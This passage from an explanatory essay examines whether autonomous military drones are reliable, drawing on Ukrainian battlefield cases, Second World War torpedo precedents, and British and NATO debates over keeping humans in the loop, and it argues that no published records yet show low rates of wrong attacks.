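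The other reason is that operators die. The pilot of a short-range drone has to be fairly near the front, and radio transmissions can reveal the pilot's position. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70% of its drone operators in a single week, and that many frontline units have only 50–60% of the soldiers they should have.

A weapon doesn't strictly have to be fully autonomous to protect its operators or resist jamming. Ukraine plans in the near term to let operators fly drones from anywhere in the country, which would protect the operators but not the signal. Ukrainian and Russian forces also fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed but limits the range and can snag. Autonomy is attractive because it addresses both problems at once and, as the price of the guidance module suggests, fairly cheaply.

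A commander in this situation compares an unreliable drone with the alternatives, which may be sending soldiers forward or losing the position. A peacetime organisation can usually stop work until it has fixed a fault, but the wartime US Navy kept firing torpedoes that sometimes circled back. It lost 52 submarines in the Second World War, only about two of them to their own torpedoes, so Japanese forces were a far greater danger to their crews.

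However, the submariners bore that risk themselves. Sailors on a carrier's flight deck also have a strong reason to report a near miss, since the next accident could hurt them. When a drone attacks the wrong people, it harms strangers, and its users may never hear about it, but wasted drones show up at once in the accounts. An army is therefore likely to put more effort into raising the hit rate than into reducing wrong attacks, unless somebody requires it to count both.

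Some developers are cautious for practical reasons. A Ukrainian developer who gave only the name Vadym told The Public's *Artificial intelligence is already on the front lines* that his company could turn on full autonomy, but needed more experience and feedback from troops to know when it was safe. His approach is similar to Captain Galluch's advice to build a little and test a little, but the company would be testing in a war.

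### The British and NATO debates

Countries that are not at war have begun to reconsider their own limits on autonomous weapons. British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. In February 2026 the government began reviewing its rules for uncrewed and autonomous military systems. In May Al Carns, as armed forces minister, told the *Financial Times* that there must be a human in the loop, but also "the ability to take the human out of the loop when required".

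Carns said this was consistent with existing policy, and it may be. Britain told the UN in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But it defined these as weapons that operate without context-appropriate human involvement or outside human responsibility. A government could argue that choosing the area, time and type of target before launch is enough involvement in some contexts. NATO's principles are just as flexible. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, they call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

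The *Financial Times* describes a growing debate inside NATO about whether to relax such limits. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) quotes a senior US special operations officer who urged care to ensure that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". In 2014 David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, led a commission that doubted autonomous weapons could safely tell civilians from combatants. He now thinks software could take account of the factors that a drone operator weighs, according to Mail.ru's summary of an interview in *The Guardian*.

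Omand's argument is at least partly about what machines can do, whereas Carns argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". An enemy's behaviour may be a good reason to accept more risk, but it doesn't show that the risk has fallen. Britain could therefore change its policy without anyone having shown that the weapons are more reliable.

Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, report that Britain plans to spend over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, and they want mandatory testing to go with the investment. In August, Britain also became the first foreign partner to gain access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, where it can train military AI on battlefield data. The data could help with testing because real combat footage includes the smoke, damage and camouflage that test ranges lack, but footage alone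 does not show which past attacks were mistakes. Overton (2026), in *Autonomous military targeting*, criticises the Ministry of Defence for failing to record civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry would struggle to calculate a rate of wrong attacks for any weapon, with or without a crew.

### Whether use amounts to a precedent

To serve as evidence of high reliability, a past case would need a count of how often the weapon operated alone, a count of its wrong attacks, and a way to find unreported mistakes. None of the recent cases has even a count of how often the weapon operated alone. They are also a skewed sample, because flights on which nothing notable happened went unreported. A developer described the Chasiv Yar test as a success, and the Zaporizhzhia drone drew attention because people died.

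Cutting the link to the operator makes this harder to correct. Such drones may leave no operator logs or video for investigators, according to Small Wars Journal. In Zaporizhzhia, some of the most useful evidence came from similar drones that had failed to explode, so a weapon that never failed might leave outsiders with even less.

The older weapons are a partial precedent. Navies accepted weapons that nobody could recall, as long as the target was distinctive and few other things were nearby. Even so, some torpedoes sank the submarines that fired them, and a solar storm set off a minefield. None of these weapons has a published record showing a very low rate of wrong attacks over many uses in war.

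Scharre wrote in 2018 that no fully autonomous weapon had been highly reliable, but hardly any had been used by then. Armies are now starting to use them, and his claim has still not been refuted, mainly because nobody has published the figures that could refute it.
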